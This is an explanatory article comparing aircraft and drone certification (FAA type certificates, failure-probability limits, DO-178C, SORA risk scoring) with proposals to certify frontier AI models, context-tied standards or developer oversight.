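# Should AI Systems Be Certified Like Aircraft, or Held to Standards Set for Each Use?

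## What certification is, and what the dispute is about

Certification is a formal statement, by an authority or an independent body, that something meets a written standard. Governments and industries use it for aircraft, radio transmitters, refrigerators, food workers and the management of whole companies. In 2026 several AI developers and legislators proposed something comparable for the most capable AI models. Their proposals intensified an older disagreement about whether anyone can usefully certify the model itself, or only a particular product built on it or the company that made it. Most of the vocabulary comes from engineering and trade law, and people on different sides sometimes use it differently.

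### Standards, certificates and licences

A standard is a written statement of what a product, process or organisation must satisfy. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) distinguish performance standards from design standards. A performance standard for a water pipe might set the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test method, but leave the choice of material to the manufacturer. A design standard might require copper of a certain gauge and diameter, which rules out stainless steel even if it withstands the same pressure. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible, because standards should not hinder innovation. They also want a standard to cover every characteristic that matters for its purpose. For example, a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating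 element is not enough for a buyer to know whether the pot is electrically safe.

Conformity assessment is any procedure for checking whether something meets a standard, such as a laboratory test, an inspection or an audit of records. The maker, a customer or an outsider with no stake in the product can do the checking. A maker's statement that its own product meets the standard is called a supplier's declaration. Carnahan and Phelps regard such declarations as generally suitable where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. Certification is a statement by an independent body that the product meets the standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, says that such a statement conveys assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee.

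In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, only third parties issue "certification", and regulators who protect the public count as second parties, alongside customers. On a strict reading, then, an aviation authority does not certify aircraft. Hardly anyone outside standards work uses the word that way, and in the AI debate it also covers statements by public authorities.

A licence is a permission from the government, without which an activity is illegal. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes it from a certification, such as a project manager's, which comes from a non-governmental body and gives no legal authority to work. But the terms are not used consistently. The Bureau notes that states may call a teacher's credential a certification although it is legally a licence. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute on how US federal agencies make decisions, defines "license" to include an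 agency's certificate or approval. By that definition, the type certificate, an aviation authority's approval of an aircraft design, is also a licence. So when somebody proposes to "certify" AI models, it is worth asking whether a developer could still release a model that failed.

Certificates also differ in whether they cover a product, an organisation or a person. An ENERGY STAR label on a refrigerator means that an independent body has checked the product against the programme's efficiency criteria. An ISO 9001 certificate means that auditors have examined how an organisation manages quality. A certificate from the US National Registry of Food Safety Professionals means that a person has passed an examination. A bakery could own the refrigerator, hold the ISO 9001 certificate and employ a certified baker without anyone having tested its bread.

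The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), written by an international expert group, reports that buyers and others often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates. The mistake is easy to make with AI because one of the early international standards, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. The group doubted that management-system certificates would satisfy laws that require specific AI systems to be certified.

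### One model in three products

Suppose a company sells access to one language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. Three customers build on it. The first makes a homework helper for schoolchildren. The second, a hospital supplier, makes a triage tool that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and suggests whom doctors should see first. The third, a software firm, makes an agent, a program that takes actions as well as giving answers, and connects it to a company's accounts so it can pay invoices. What could an assessor truthfully write on a single certificate covering all three?

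An assessor could report quite a lot about an AI model itself, including how much it helped test subjects with the steps towards a biological weapon, how often it made false statements when answering a fixed set of questions, and how well the developer guards its weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model). These findings would apply only roughly to each product built on the model, since each customer adds software that may strengthen or weaken the original safeguards.

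The hospital could not learn from them whether the tool ranks an elderly patient with atypical heart attack symptoms too low, and an accountant could not learn whether a forged invoice could cause the agent to send money. Those answers depend on the patients, the permissions the company has granted, and whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. Some requirements also conflict between uses. A rule against discussing drug doses makes sense for eleven-year-olds but could hurt someone in an emergency department. The accountant would want the agent to stop for human confirmation before every large payment, but stopping for confirmation would make a homework helper useless.

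ISO/IEC defines verification as confirming that a claim about past events or existing results is true, and validation as confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Our assessor could verify the model's test results once for everybody, but would have to validate the three uses separately. An honest single certificate would therefore have a narrow scope, and the risk is that readers would think it covered more, as with the coffee pot and its cord. The Schwartz Reisman Institute lists this gap between the setting in which developers train a model and the setting in which someone else uses it as one reason established certification methods don't work well for AI.

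The narrow certificate may still be worth having. If the greatest fear is a biological weapon, the facts that matter most could be about the model itself, and the hospital supplier would struggle to discover them alone.

### Four choices

US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, complain that the media call all of them "AI legislation", even though Colorado's AI Act deals with bias in automated decisions and California's SB 53 with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Talk of certifying AI similarly tends to lump together four choices that a legislator could make separately.

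**Are the criteria fixed, or do they depend on the use?** Fixed-criteria certification applies one published set of requirements to a product wherever it is used. Under a context-tied standard, the requirements depend on the stated use, users and surroundings, so the triage tool and the homework helper would face different tests.

This is separate from whether the law requires compliance. Under World Trade Organization rules, as the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* explains them, a technical regulation is compulsory and a "standard" is voluntary, but both can cover the same product characteristics. Carnahan and Phelps give examples of every combination. ENERGY STAR is voluntary, and its criteria for a refrigerator are the same in any kitchen. The US Federal Communications Commission requires makers of radio transmitters to obtain certification, whoever the buyer is. Children's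 products must pass independent tests because of who will use them. ISO 22000, a food-safety management standard, is specific to organisations in the food chain and, like other ISO standards, is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

For *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, asked experts in other industries about certification and found a similar mixture. Regulation drives certification in aerospace and nuclear safety. Elsewhere firms seek it for a competitive advantage, and voluntary schemes can add to compulsory ones. Context-tied standards can also be compulsory. A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, would have required companies to write impact assessments for AI used in decisions about jobs, loans or health care. A dislike of compulsory approval is therefore not reason alone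 to prefer context-tied standards.

Assessors could judge the model, the finished system or the developer. The EU's AI Act separates the first two. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a model as a component and a system as a specific setup that someone can deploy for some use, though LawAI finds the distinction somewhat artificial. The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by developers' ability to build it into many different downstream systems, according to the definition reproduced in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*. The example above has one model, three systems and one developer of the model.

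Most of the 2026 proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* also ties the label to the current state of the art, so a model can leave the category without changing. Lawmakers have used similar terms. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites "dual-use foundation models", from a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked, and the EU's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It warns that the phrases are not synonymous.

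Capability is hard to write into a statute, so drafters have often used training compute instead. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) defines training compute as the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal from the AI company Anthropic, sets it at a tenth of that, 10^25, and would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

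The count of training compute depends partly on judgment. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether it should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a training run that crashed and restarted from an earlier point. Two states could answer differently, and the law would then cover the same model in only one of them. The count also leaves out the computing a model uses while working on an answer, and many models do better with more of it.

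Ball and Ramakrishnan separate a law's trigger, which determines when it applies, from its substance, which is what it requires. Under Anthropic's proposal, the trigger depends on both the model and the company, while the tests are mainly of the model. A legislature could instead use a model's training compute to decide which companies to inspect, and have inspectors examine those companies' security, staff vetting and internal procedures.

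**Does the check come before release or after?** Curl and Rozenshtein class licensing and pre-release testing as checks before release, and incident reports and takedown orders as checks after it. Liability in court is partly both, since it compensates victims afterwards and gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand. Prevention is worth more when nobody can undo the harm, which may be true for a patient whom the triage tool ranked too low but isn't for a wrong date in a history essay. However, prevention requires someone to predict the harm, which is difficult for a technology with so many applications, and it can restrict much that is harmless. Waiting lets regulators learn from what goes wrong, but only after people have been harmed.

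Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, objects to regulating AI based on what it could do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the opposite side in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calling for aviation-style rules that would let the authorities block or reverse a release. The power to reverse a release implies that checks before release can be combined with checks afterwards. Certification schemes often include surveillance, which means repeated checks that the original finding still holds. For instance, the private bodies that certify radio transmitters in the United States must keep testing samples of products they have already approved.

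**Who decides?** Somebody has to write the criteria, run the tests, rule on the results and make sure that the testers are competent, but one institution need not do all of it. Amodei would accept testing by either a government agency or private organisations under government inspection, but would leave the power to block a model with the government. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies under government oversight certify developers who choose to take part, and that those developers gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

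The Schwartz Reisman Institute group thinks that governments have to set the goals, because standards committees lack the democratic standing to decide what "responsible" AI should mean. Proposals tend to be least detailed on the practical questions of assessment, if one prominent case is a guide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a plan from OpenAI, found that the plan covered federal preemption (the overriding of state laws) in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing.

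### The three positions

People have proposed three broad approaches to these choices. The first is to certify the model, with assessors testing each frontier model against published requirements before its release. The second is to set standards for each use, so that the rules depend on the context in which people propose to use a system, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* recommends. The third, which Ball and Ramakrishnan favour for the frontier, is to check the developer, with oversight focused mainly on the company's procedures and activities as a whole.

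## How an airliner and its software are certified

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives three approvals before an airliner carries passengers. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the manufacturer's ability to build copies of it, and an airworthiness certificate covers each individual aircraft. The type certificate takes longest, and the FAA estimates five to nine years for a completely new design. Airliners belong to the "transport category", which according to the FAA's *Transport Airplanes* includes any multi-engine aeroplane with more than 19 seats or a take-off weight above 19,000 pounds.

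### From application to type certificate

A manufacturer first briefs the FAA on the proposed aircraft and submits an application with a three-view drawing and preliminary data. The two sides then work out the certification basis, which is the list of requirements the design must meet. The manufacturer can propose alternatives, but the agency decides the final list, according to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026). Under eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the part of the federal regulations that governs the process, the list normally consists of the rules in force on the day of the application, so the manufacturer doesn't have to keep up with new rules while it designs the aircraft. An application for an airliner normally lapses after five years. A manufacturer that needs longer can apply again or ask for an extension, which requires it to meet a version of the rules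 no more than five years old when the certificate is issued.

Although aviation is the usual model for certification against fixed criteria, the FAA writes some requirements for a single product. When a novel feature makes the published rules inadequate, the FAA issues special conditions, which are extra requirements meant to achieve the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. Electric air taxis that take off vertically, for example, must currently meet special conditions before the FAA will certify them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft*. A manufacturer can also miss a requirement and still pass if it persuades the FAA that something else in the design makes up for it. Engineers work through such questions in documents called issue papers, for which the FAA (2010) set standard procedures.

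The next step is to agree on the means of compliance, the method of showing that the design meets each requirement. The manufacturer drafts certification plans that specify the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it will use, and the FAA decides whether they are technically sound. To avoid starting afresh each time, the agency publishes advisory circulars describing methods it will accept, though manufacturers may use others if they can justify them. Alp, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, calls testing a centrepiece of compliance but notes that some features need no test because analysis, inspection or an earlier finding is enough.

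The manufacturer tests the aircraft before the FAA does. It must also check that the prototype matches the drawings, and it may not alter the prototype between that check and the FAA's tests, so that the agency tests the aircraft described in the paperwork. Flight tests can begin only after the manufacturer has shown that the structure meets the rules and has finished the necessary ground tests. The FAA delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' own staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* recounts how this practice raised concerns after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

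At the end, the manufacturer states in writing that it has complied. If the FAA agrees, it has to issue the certificate, because the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* uses the word "shall". The agency can't reject a compliant design because it dislikes the company or doubts that another airliner is needed. It keeps some discretion, because the regulations also require it to find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. Anyone drafting a similar law for AI would have to decide how broad to make that second test. A broader test could catch dangers that the published criteria missed, but it would leave developers less sure what they had to satisfy.

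### Production and service

To grant a production certificate, the FAA audits the manufacturer's quality system, including its control of materials and suppliers, to check that the factory can build the approved design correctly. The AEA's *FAA expands applicability and revises SMS* reports that since 2024 the FAA has also required companies that hold both a type and a production certificate for the same product to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks. Aviation thus already checks the developer as well as the product. Finally, each finished aircraft is inspected and receives an airworthiness certificate if it matches the approved design and is in a safe condition.

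The manufacturer's duties continue once the aircraft is flying. Later design changes need approval, and the company must report certain failures to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they have happened. The eCFR list includes engine failures, fires caused by a system, and the loss of more than one hydraulic system during a flight. The company must also report any defect that could cause one of these events.

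If the problem lies in the design, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair, modify or stop flying the affected aircraft. In January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire on a parked Boeing 787 in Boston, and nine days later another began smoking in flight over Japan. The same day, the FAA issued an emergency directive grounding every 787 on the US register. Most directives are far less dramatic. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2020) counted 1,809 of them from 2013 to 2017, or nearly one a day, across all kinds of aircraft and equipment. That number is partly a sign that certification misses a great deal and partly a sign that the follow-up works. Directives depend on manufacturers being required to report quickly and on a register of who owns every aircraft. A regulator of another technology might lack these.

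### How unlikely a failure must be

The most important requirement for an airliner's systems is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. Under this section, the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely the failure must be. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) contains the current version, and the agency's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how to comply.

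Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They ask what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions, such as steering, braking or pressurising the cabin, stopped or did the wrong thing. They call each bad outcome a failure condition, whatever combination of faults causes it, and classify it by severity.

| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
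|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 (10^-3), with no calculation needed |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 (10^-5) |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to fly reliably, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million (10^-7) |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion (10^-9) |

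A fifth class, for failures with no effect on safety, has no limit. The probabilities are averages over the life of the whole fleet. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, would fly 75 million hours. A failure condition with a probability of one in a billion per hour would have about a 7% chance of ever happening in that fleet. Nobody can fly prototypes for billions of hours to confirm such a figure, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts.

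The rule also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Designers must assume that any one part will break and show that the aircraft survives. The FAA allows exceptions only where any experienced person would agree that the failure won't happen, and it forbids using probabilities to make that argument.

The figure of one in a billion has a rather rough origin, according to the FAA. In the 1960s the British authorities certifying Concorde started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours. They guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of those accidents, which suggested a limit of one in ten million hours for all system failures together. Because adding up every hazard proved impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the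 total, or one in a billion hours.

The FAA says that these figures are not accident targets. It has kept them because aircraft designed with them have been acceptably safe. Their safety record is good evidence for the whole method, which includes backup systems and a lot of engineering judgment, but it doesn't show that the figures are right. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA accepts a result up to three times the limit for the two most severe classes. It also does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure happens.

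The 787's battery shows how far off an estimate can be. Boeing had calculated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours when two batteries emitted smoke within two weeks of each other.

In some areas the FAA doesn't ask for a probability. The agency considers it infeasible to calculate how often pilots will make mistakes, so specialists judge whether a crew could reasonably notice a problem and respond, and they may test this in a simulator. Some of the equipment for emergency evacuations is exempt from the probability limits because evacuations vary too much for anyone to define representative scenarios. The FAA instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability.

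### An example: losing control of pitch

An imaginary airliner has two flight-control computers, each able to move the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, on its own. Real airliners usually have more. The function being assessed is pitch control. The hazard assessment might class the loss of one computer as major, because the aircraft can still fly but has no backup. Losing both would be catastrophic, because the pilots could not continue the flight and land safely. The limit on the probability of losing both is therefore one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may cause that loss.

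Suppose an airliner has two channels, each a computer with its own power supply and actuators, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. Neither channel alone comes close to the limit of one failure in a billion hours. But if both work at take-off and they fail independently, the chance of losing both in a one-hour flight is 10^-5 × 10^-5, or one in ten billion. The margin is smaller on longer flights. Over ten hours, each channel has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, so the chance of losing both is one in 100 million, which averages one in a billion per hour, exactly the limit.

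Hidden failures make the overall limit harder to meet. Suppose the second computer is a standby, and nobody would notice that it had failed until mechanics checked it. The 2024 rule tightened the requirements for such pairs of failures. The manufacturer must show that adding further protection is impractical, and the chance that the standby has already failed may not exceed one in 1,000. The overall limit still applies, and because the active computer fails once in 100,000 hours, it requires that chance to stay below one in 10,000. If the standby fails at the same rate as the active computer, a person or an automatic test must check it every ten flight hours.

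This arithmetic assumes that the channels fail independently. If just one in every thousand channel failures had a cause that also disabled the other channel, the pair would fail about once in 100 million hours, ten times the limit. To deal with this, the FAA counts failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it doesn't allow a single failure to be catastrophic. Its examples of shared causes include leaking fluids, a lost power supply, a sensor that feeds both systems, and maintenance mistakes.

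To find shared causes of failure, engineers examine each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours, consider outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and search for errors that could affect both channels. An accident in 1989 showed that physical separation matters as much as duplicate parts. A United Airlines DC-10 had three hydraulic systems, any of which could power its flight controls, but debris from a bursting engine disabled all three. The crew steered with the remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, where more than 100 people died.

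Identical software is another shared cause. If both computers run the same program, the same unusual input can make both go wrong at once, so a second copy gives no protection. Design assurance levels address this risk by setting how rigorously a company must develop a function, according to the harm its failure could do. The levels run from A for catastrophic effects, through B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor, to E for none.

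In our example, two computers running the same program would both need level A. The industry guideline ARP4754 allows lower levels if separate teams develop two different channels from different requirements. The manufacturer can then develop one channel to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B, provided that neither channel could by itself cause something that calls for a higher level than its own. The reasoning is that an error in one channel would do no great harm unless the other had an error at the same point.

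These combinations rest on engineering judgment, as nobody has measured how often errors survive at each level. There is also evidence that separate teams don't make fully independent errors. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million test inputs through 27 programs that different students had written to the same specification. Several programs failed on the same input much more often than independent errors would predict, perhaps because some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. Different designs still help, but multiplying their failure rates would overstate the benefit.

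### What DO-178C requires of software

The FAA recognises the process described in a document called DO-178C as an acceptable way to develop airborne software. It may be possible to test a simple device exhaustively, but a program with just two 32-bit inputs has about 18 billion billion combinations of values, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years. For complex systems the FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code.

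DO-178C lists objectives that a developer must show it has met, such as having tests that cover every requirement. The number of objectives depends on the software's level. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

| Level | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | How thoroughly the tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Each condition in a decision affects the result by itself |
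| B | 69 | 18 | Each decision comes out both ways |
| C | 62 | 5 | Each statement runs at least once |
| D | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Level A has only nine more objectives than level C. Much of the extra work comes from independent checks and more demanding tests.

Developers start from what the aircraft needs and write high-level requirements for the software, then more detailed low-level requirements, and then code. According to Zietsman's *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), an assessor at level A must be able to trace each requirement down to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace any piece of code back up to the requirement that justifies it. Code that can't be traced to a requirement counts as a fault even if it works perfectly.

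Structural coverage, in the table's last column, measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Developers write the tests from the requirements, then check which parts of the code they exercised. Ground spoilers, for example, are panels that rise from the wings after landing to press the aircraft onto its wheels. Under a simplified rule, they deploy if the pilot has armed them and either there is weight on both main landing gears or the wheels are spinning fast. For level C, one test in which they deploy might be enough. Level B needs another in which they don't. Level A needs at least four, which together show that arming, weight and wheel speed can each change the outcome while the other two stay the same. If some code never runs in any test, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

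But the tests can't catch a mistake in the requirements. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with spoiler logic much like this landed at Warsaw in rain and a crosswind. It touched down on one main landing gear first, and its wheels skimmed over the water without spinning up. Because neither condition was true, the spoilers stayed down for about nine seconds, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Two people died. One of the four level A tests covers this situation, with the spoilers armed, weight not on both gears, and no wheel speed. Its expected result is that the spoilers stay down, so the software would have passed.

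DO-178C grades how a company developed its software, not how often the software fails. Hardware wears out, so engineers can estimate its failure rate from experience with similar parts. A programming error is present from the start but has no effect until a particular input triggers it. The FAA distinguishes errors from the failures they may cause. In the pitch-control example, the figure of one failure in 100,000 hours covers only the hardware. The software has a level instead of a failure rate, and level A does not mean that a program fails less than once in a billion hours.

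The main evidence for this approach is that flying is very safe, which Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, attribute to rigorous certification. It is hard to say how much of this safety is due to DO-178C, because airliners also have backup systems and well-trained pilots. For example, we can't tell from the safety record what the nine extra objectives of level A achieve.

The level depends on the job the software does in a particular aircraft. Luettig and colleagues assessed the hazards of an experimental system that recognises which lights are connected to it. Total failure of the system is hazardous when it runs the emergency lighting but has no effect on safety when it runs ordinary cabin lights. They assign the first use to level A and the second to level D. Section 25.1309 likewise applies to equipment as installed on the aircraft. An airline supplier couldn't obtain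 one safety finding for a program and rely on it wherever the program was installed. Certifying one language model for both a homework helper and a hospital raises the same difficulty.

### Who writes the standards

The FAA writes the binding rules, but committees write most of the detailed methods. RTCA, a US non-profit, developed DO-178C with EUROCAE, its European counterpart. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes ARP4754 and a companion guide to safety assessment. Manufacturers, suppliers and regulators all send experts to these committees, and the FAA then recognises the results in advisory circulars. This arrangement gives the regulator knowledge it might not have itself, but it also gives the companies a large say in how they must prove that their products are safe.

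Much of the pressure for change comes from accidents. The FAA says its 2024 rule addresses four recommendations from US accident investigators. Two came from the investigation of a Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people, after its rudder moved the wrong way. The investigators wanted future airliners to have reliable backup for the rudder and to be able to land after a flight control jams. The third recommendation concerned failures due to wear, and followed the loss of an Alaska Airlines jet in 2000 after a worn-out part in its tail failed. In the fourth, made after the 787 battery fires, investigators asked the FAA to make sure that manufacturers justify the assumptions and data behind their safety assessments of new technology.

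Turning such lessons into rules can take decades. The FAA set up four advisory groups on these subjects between 1992 and 1998, but they disagreed about how to treat hidden failures. A fifth group, started in 2006, produced a common set of recommendations in 2010. The agency published its proposal in 2022 and the final rule in 2024, by which time European regulators had adopted most of the changes. The FAA acknowledged that before the 2024 rule, its regulations did not prevent it from certifying an airliner in which a hidden failure combined with one further failure could cause a catastrophe. It had been filling some other gaps, such as those for new flight-control technology, by setting special conditions for one aircraft at a time.

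## Where aviation ties approval to the operation

Most aircraft do not have to meet the airliner rules. Small aeroplanes follow looser rules that depend on how many people they carry and how fast they fly. For many drones, regulators approve the planned operation, so the same drone may need little more than a declaration in one place and a type certificate in another.

### The rewriting of the small-aeroplane rules

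Part 23 of the US aviation regulations covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a take-off weight of up to 19,000 pounds. It used to sort them mainly by weight and engine type, because light aeroplanes were usually simple. When manufacturers began to build light aeroplanes that were fast and complex, the FAA tightened the rules, often by borrowing from the rules for airliners. According to the FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), some of the stricter requirements unintentionally applied to slow, simple aeroplanes too, and certifying a new design took too much time and money.

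The rules also prescribed specific design solutions. A manufacturer with a new idea often had to obtain special conditions, an exemption or a finding that its design was equally safe. A committee of manufacturers, trade associations and foreign regulators told the FAA that companies saw avoiding novel designs as the only way to limit their business risk. The committee also blamed the rules for keeping new safety equipment out of existing aeroplanes. In 2013 Congress ordered the FAA to replace the prescriptive rules with performance-based ones, and the new Part 23 took effect in August 2017.

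Spins are a good example of the change. Under the old rules, the maker of an ordinary single-engine aeroplane normally had to show that the aeroplane could recover from a one-turn spin within one further turn. Under the new rule, the aeroplane must not tend to leave controlled flight inadvertently. This addresses the danger more directly, since many fatal spins begin too near the ground for any recovery. But the new rule is also vaguer, so somebody has to decide what counts as meeting it.

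Much of that detail is now in consensus standards, which manufacturers, regulators and other experts write together at ASTM International, a standards organisation. The FAA reviews these standards and accepts them as a means of compliance, sometimes only with its own additions, as in its latest notice (FAA, 2025). A manufacturer can also propose its own method or keep following the old rules, which the FAA still accepts.

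A Part 23 type certificate still covers the design rather than a particular flight, but it can limit the conditions in which the aeroplane may fly. For example, a manufacturer can show that its aeroplane flies safely in supercooled large drops, which are unusually big droplets that freeze on contact. Or it can accept a ban on flying in them, provided the pilot can detect them and get away.

There seems to be no published study of whether the rewrite of Part 23 made certification cheaper or reduced accidents. The FAA predicted that it would cost $3.9 million and bring $27.8 million in benefits. It expected about two-thirds of the benefits to come from safety gains linked to new, stricter requirements on stalls and icing, and the other $9.9 million from cheaper certification. The FAA's *Small Airplanes* lists only one later amendment to Part 23, a set of miscellaneous changes in 2022. That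 fits the plan to update the standards and leave the regulation alone, but it doesn't show whether flying became safer.

### Scoring a drone operation

European law divides drone flights into three categories. In the "open" category, people can fly small drones low and within sight without asking permission. The "certified" category includes carrying passengers and works much like the certification of crewed aircraft. The "specific" category falls between these two, and the operator usually needs an authorisation for the planned operation.

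To get approval for an operation, drone operators commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, a group of national and regional aviation authorities. The EU adopted the current version, 2.5, in September 2025. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots are responsible for keeping their aircraft apart, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers are. JARUS chose these figures so that drones would pose no more risk to people outside the operation than crewed aviation does.

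A hypothetical drone is two metres across and has a top speed of 30 metres per second. Its owner wants to survey crops on open farmland and later to photograph roofs in a low-rise town. Both flights go beyond the pilot's sight but stay below 500 feet, in uncontrolled airspace and away from airports. The scores below come from *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), the version of SORA published by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

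The owner first describes where the drone will fly, including a margin in case it strays and a buffer on the ground where it might fall. This description resembles a self-driving car's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the car is meant to work.

The next step is to find the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size, its maximum speed and the number of people below. For a drone that measures up to three metres and flies at up to 35 metres per second, the class is 3 over large farm parcels with fewer than five people per square kilometre, and 6 over a town with up to 5,000. The most crowded part of the area determines the class for the whole flight.

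The owner can then lower the class with mitigations. Each point off the class usually represents a 90% cut in the risk to people on the ground. The owner could claim a point if most people are indoors and the drone is unlikely to break through a roof, and another for a well-tested parachute. The owner can also get credit for flying when the streets are nearly empty.

The air risk class, from a to d, reflects how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft. The farmland flight falls into class b and the town flight into class c. Observers on the ground who can see the drone and the surrounding sky can lower the class by one, though never to a. Without observers, the drone needs a way to detect and avoid other aircraft, and that method must work better in class c than in class b.

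Together the two classes determine the assurance level, from I to VI, which EASA calls the SAIL. In the published grid, each class corresponds to a level, and the higher of the two applies. Ground class 3 corresponds to level II and ground class 6 to level V, while air class b corresponds to level II and air class c to level IV. The farmland flight is therefore level II and the town flight level V.

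The level determines how strictly the owner must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover areas such as crew training, maintenance, the radio link and the drone's design. For an objective at low robustness, the owner only has to declare that it is met. At medium robustness the declaration must refer to supporting evidence, and at high robustness the authority or another outside body must check that evidence before the flights are authorised. The level also determines who examines the design, as EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) sets out.

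| Operation | Ground class | Air class | Level | Objectives not required / low / medium / high | Approval of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 3 | b | II | 6 / 10 / 1 / 0 | Mostly declarations |
| Town, no mitigations | 6 | c | V | 0 / 0 / 2 / 15 | Type certificate |
| Town, people mostly indoors | 5 | c | IV | 0 / 0 / 13 / 4 | EASA verifies the design |
| Town, people mostly indoors, with parachute and observers | 4 | b | III | 1 / 6 / 9 / 1 | Mostly declarations |

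Once the owner had taken credit for people being indoors, adding only a parachute would not lower the level of the flight over the town. The parachute would lower the ground class from 5 to 4, but the air risk would keep the flight at level IV. If the owner also used observers, the flight would drop to level III and EASA would no longer need to verify the design. The rules thus encourage operators to reduce whichever risk is currently the worst, presumably by intention.

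The owner must also consider where the drone could go if it flew away. At 30 metres per second it could travel 5.4 kilometres in three minutes, so the assessment covers the land that far beyond the planned area. If the average population density there is below 5,000 people per square kilometre, the farmland flight needs only a low level of containment, meaning measures that stop the drone from leaving its area. But if 50,000 people gather for an open-air concert within a kilometre, the same drone over the same field needs a high level, and EASA has to verify the design of the containment system.

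Finally, the owner assembles the claims and evidence into what EASA calls a comprehensive safety portfolio. This is a kind of safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

### What decides the kind of approval

The number of people exposed matters most. A drone operation whose ground risk class is still above 7 after mitigations falls outside SORA and belongs in the certified category. For small aeroplanes, the FAA describes a "safety continuum", in which it weighs the level of safety against the burden of achieving it. It reasons that most simple designs have few seats and so expose few people to risk.

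Consent also matters, because SORA's targets cover only people who are not involved in the operation. EASA expects everyone else to accept the risk knowingly and agree explicitly to take part. If our drone filmed a closed set where the whole crew had agreed, the ground class would be 1, however large the crew. But SORA does not cover carrying people, even though airline passengers choose to fly. Passengers cannot inspect the aircraft, so their consent depends on trusting that someone competent has.

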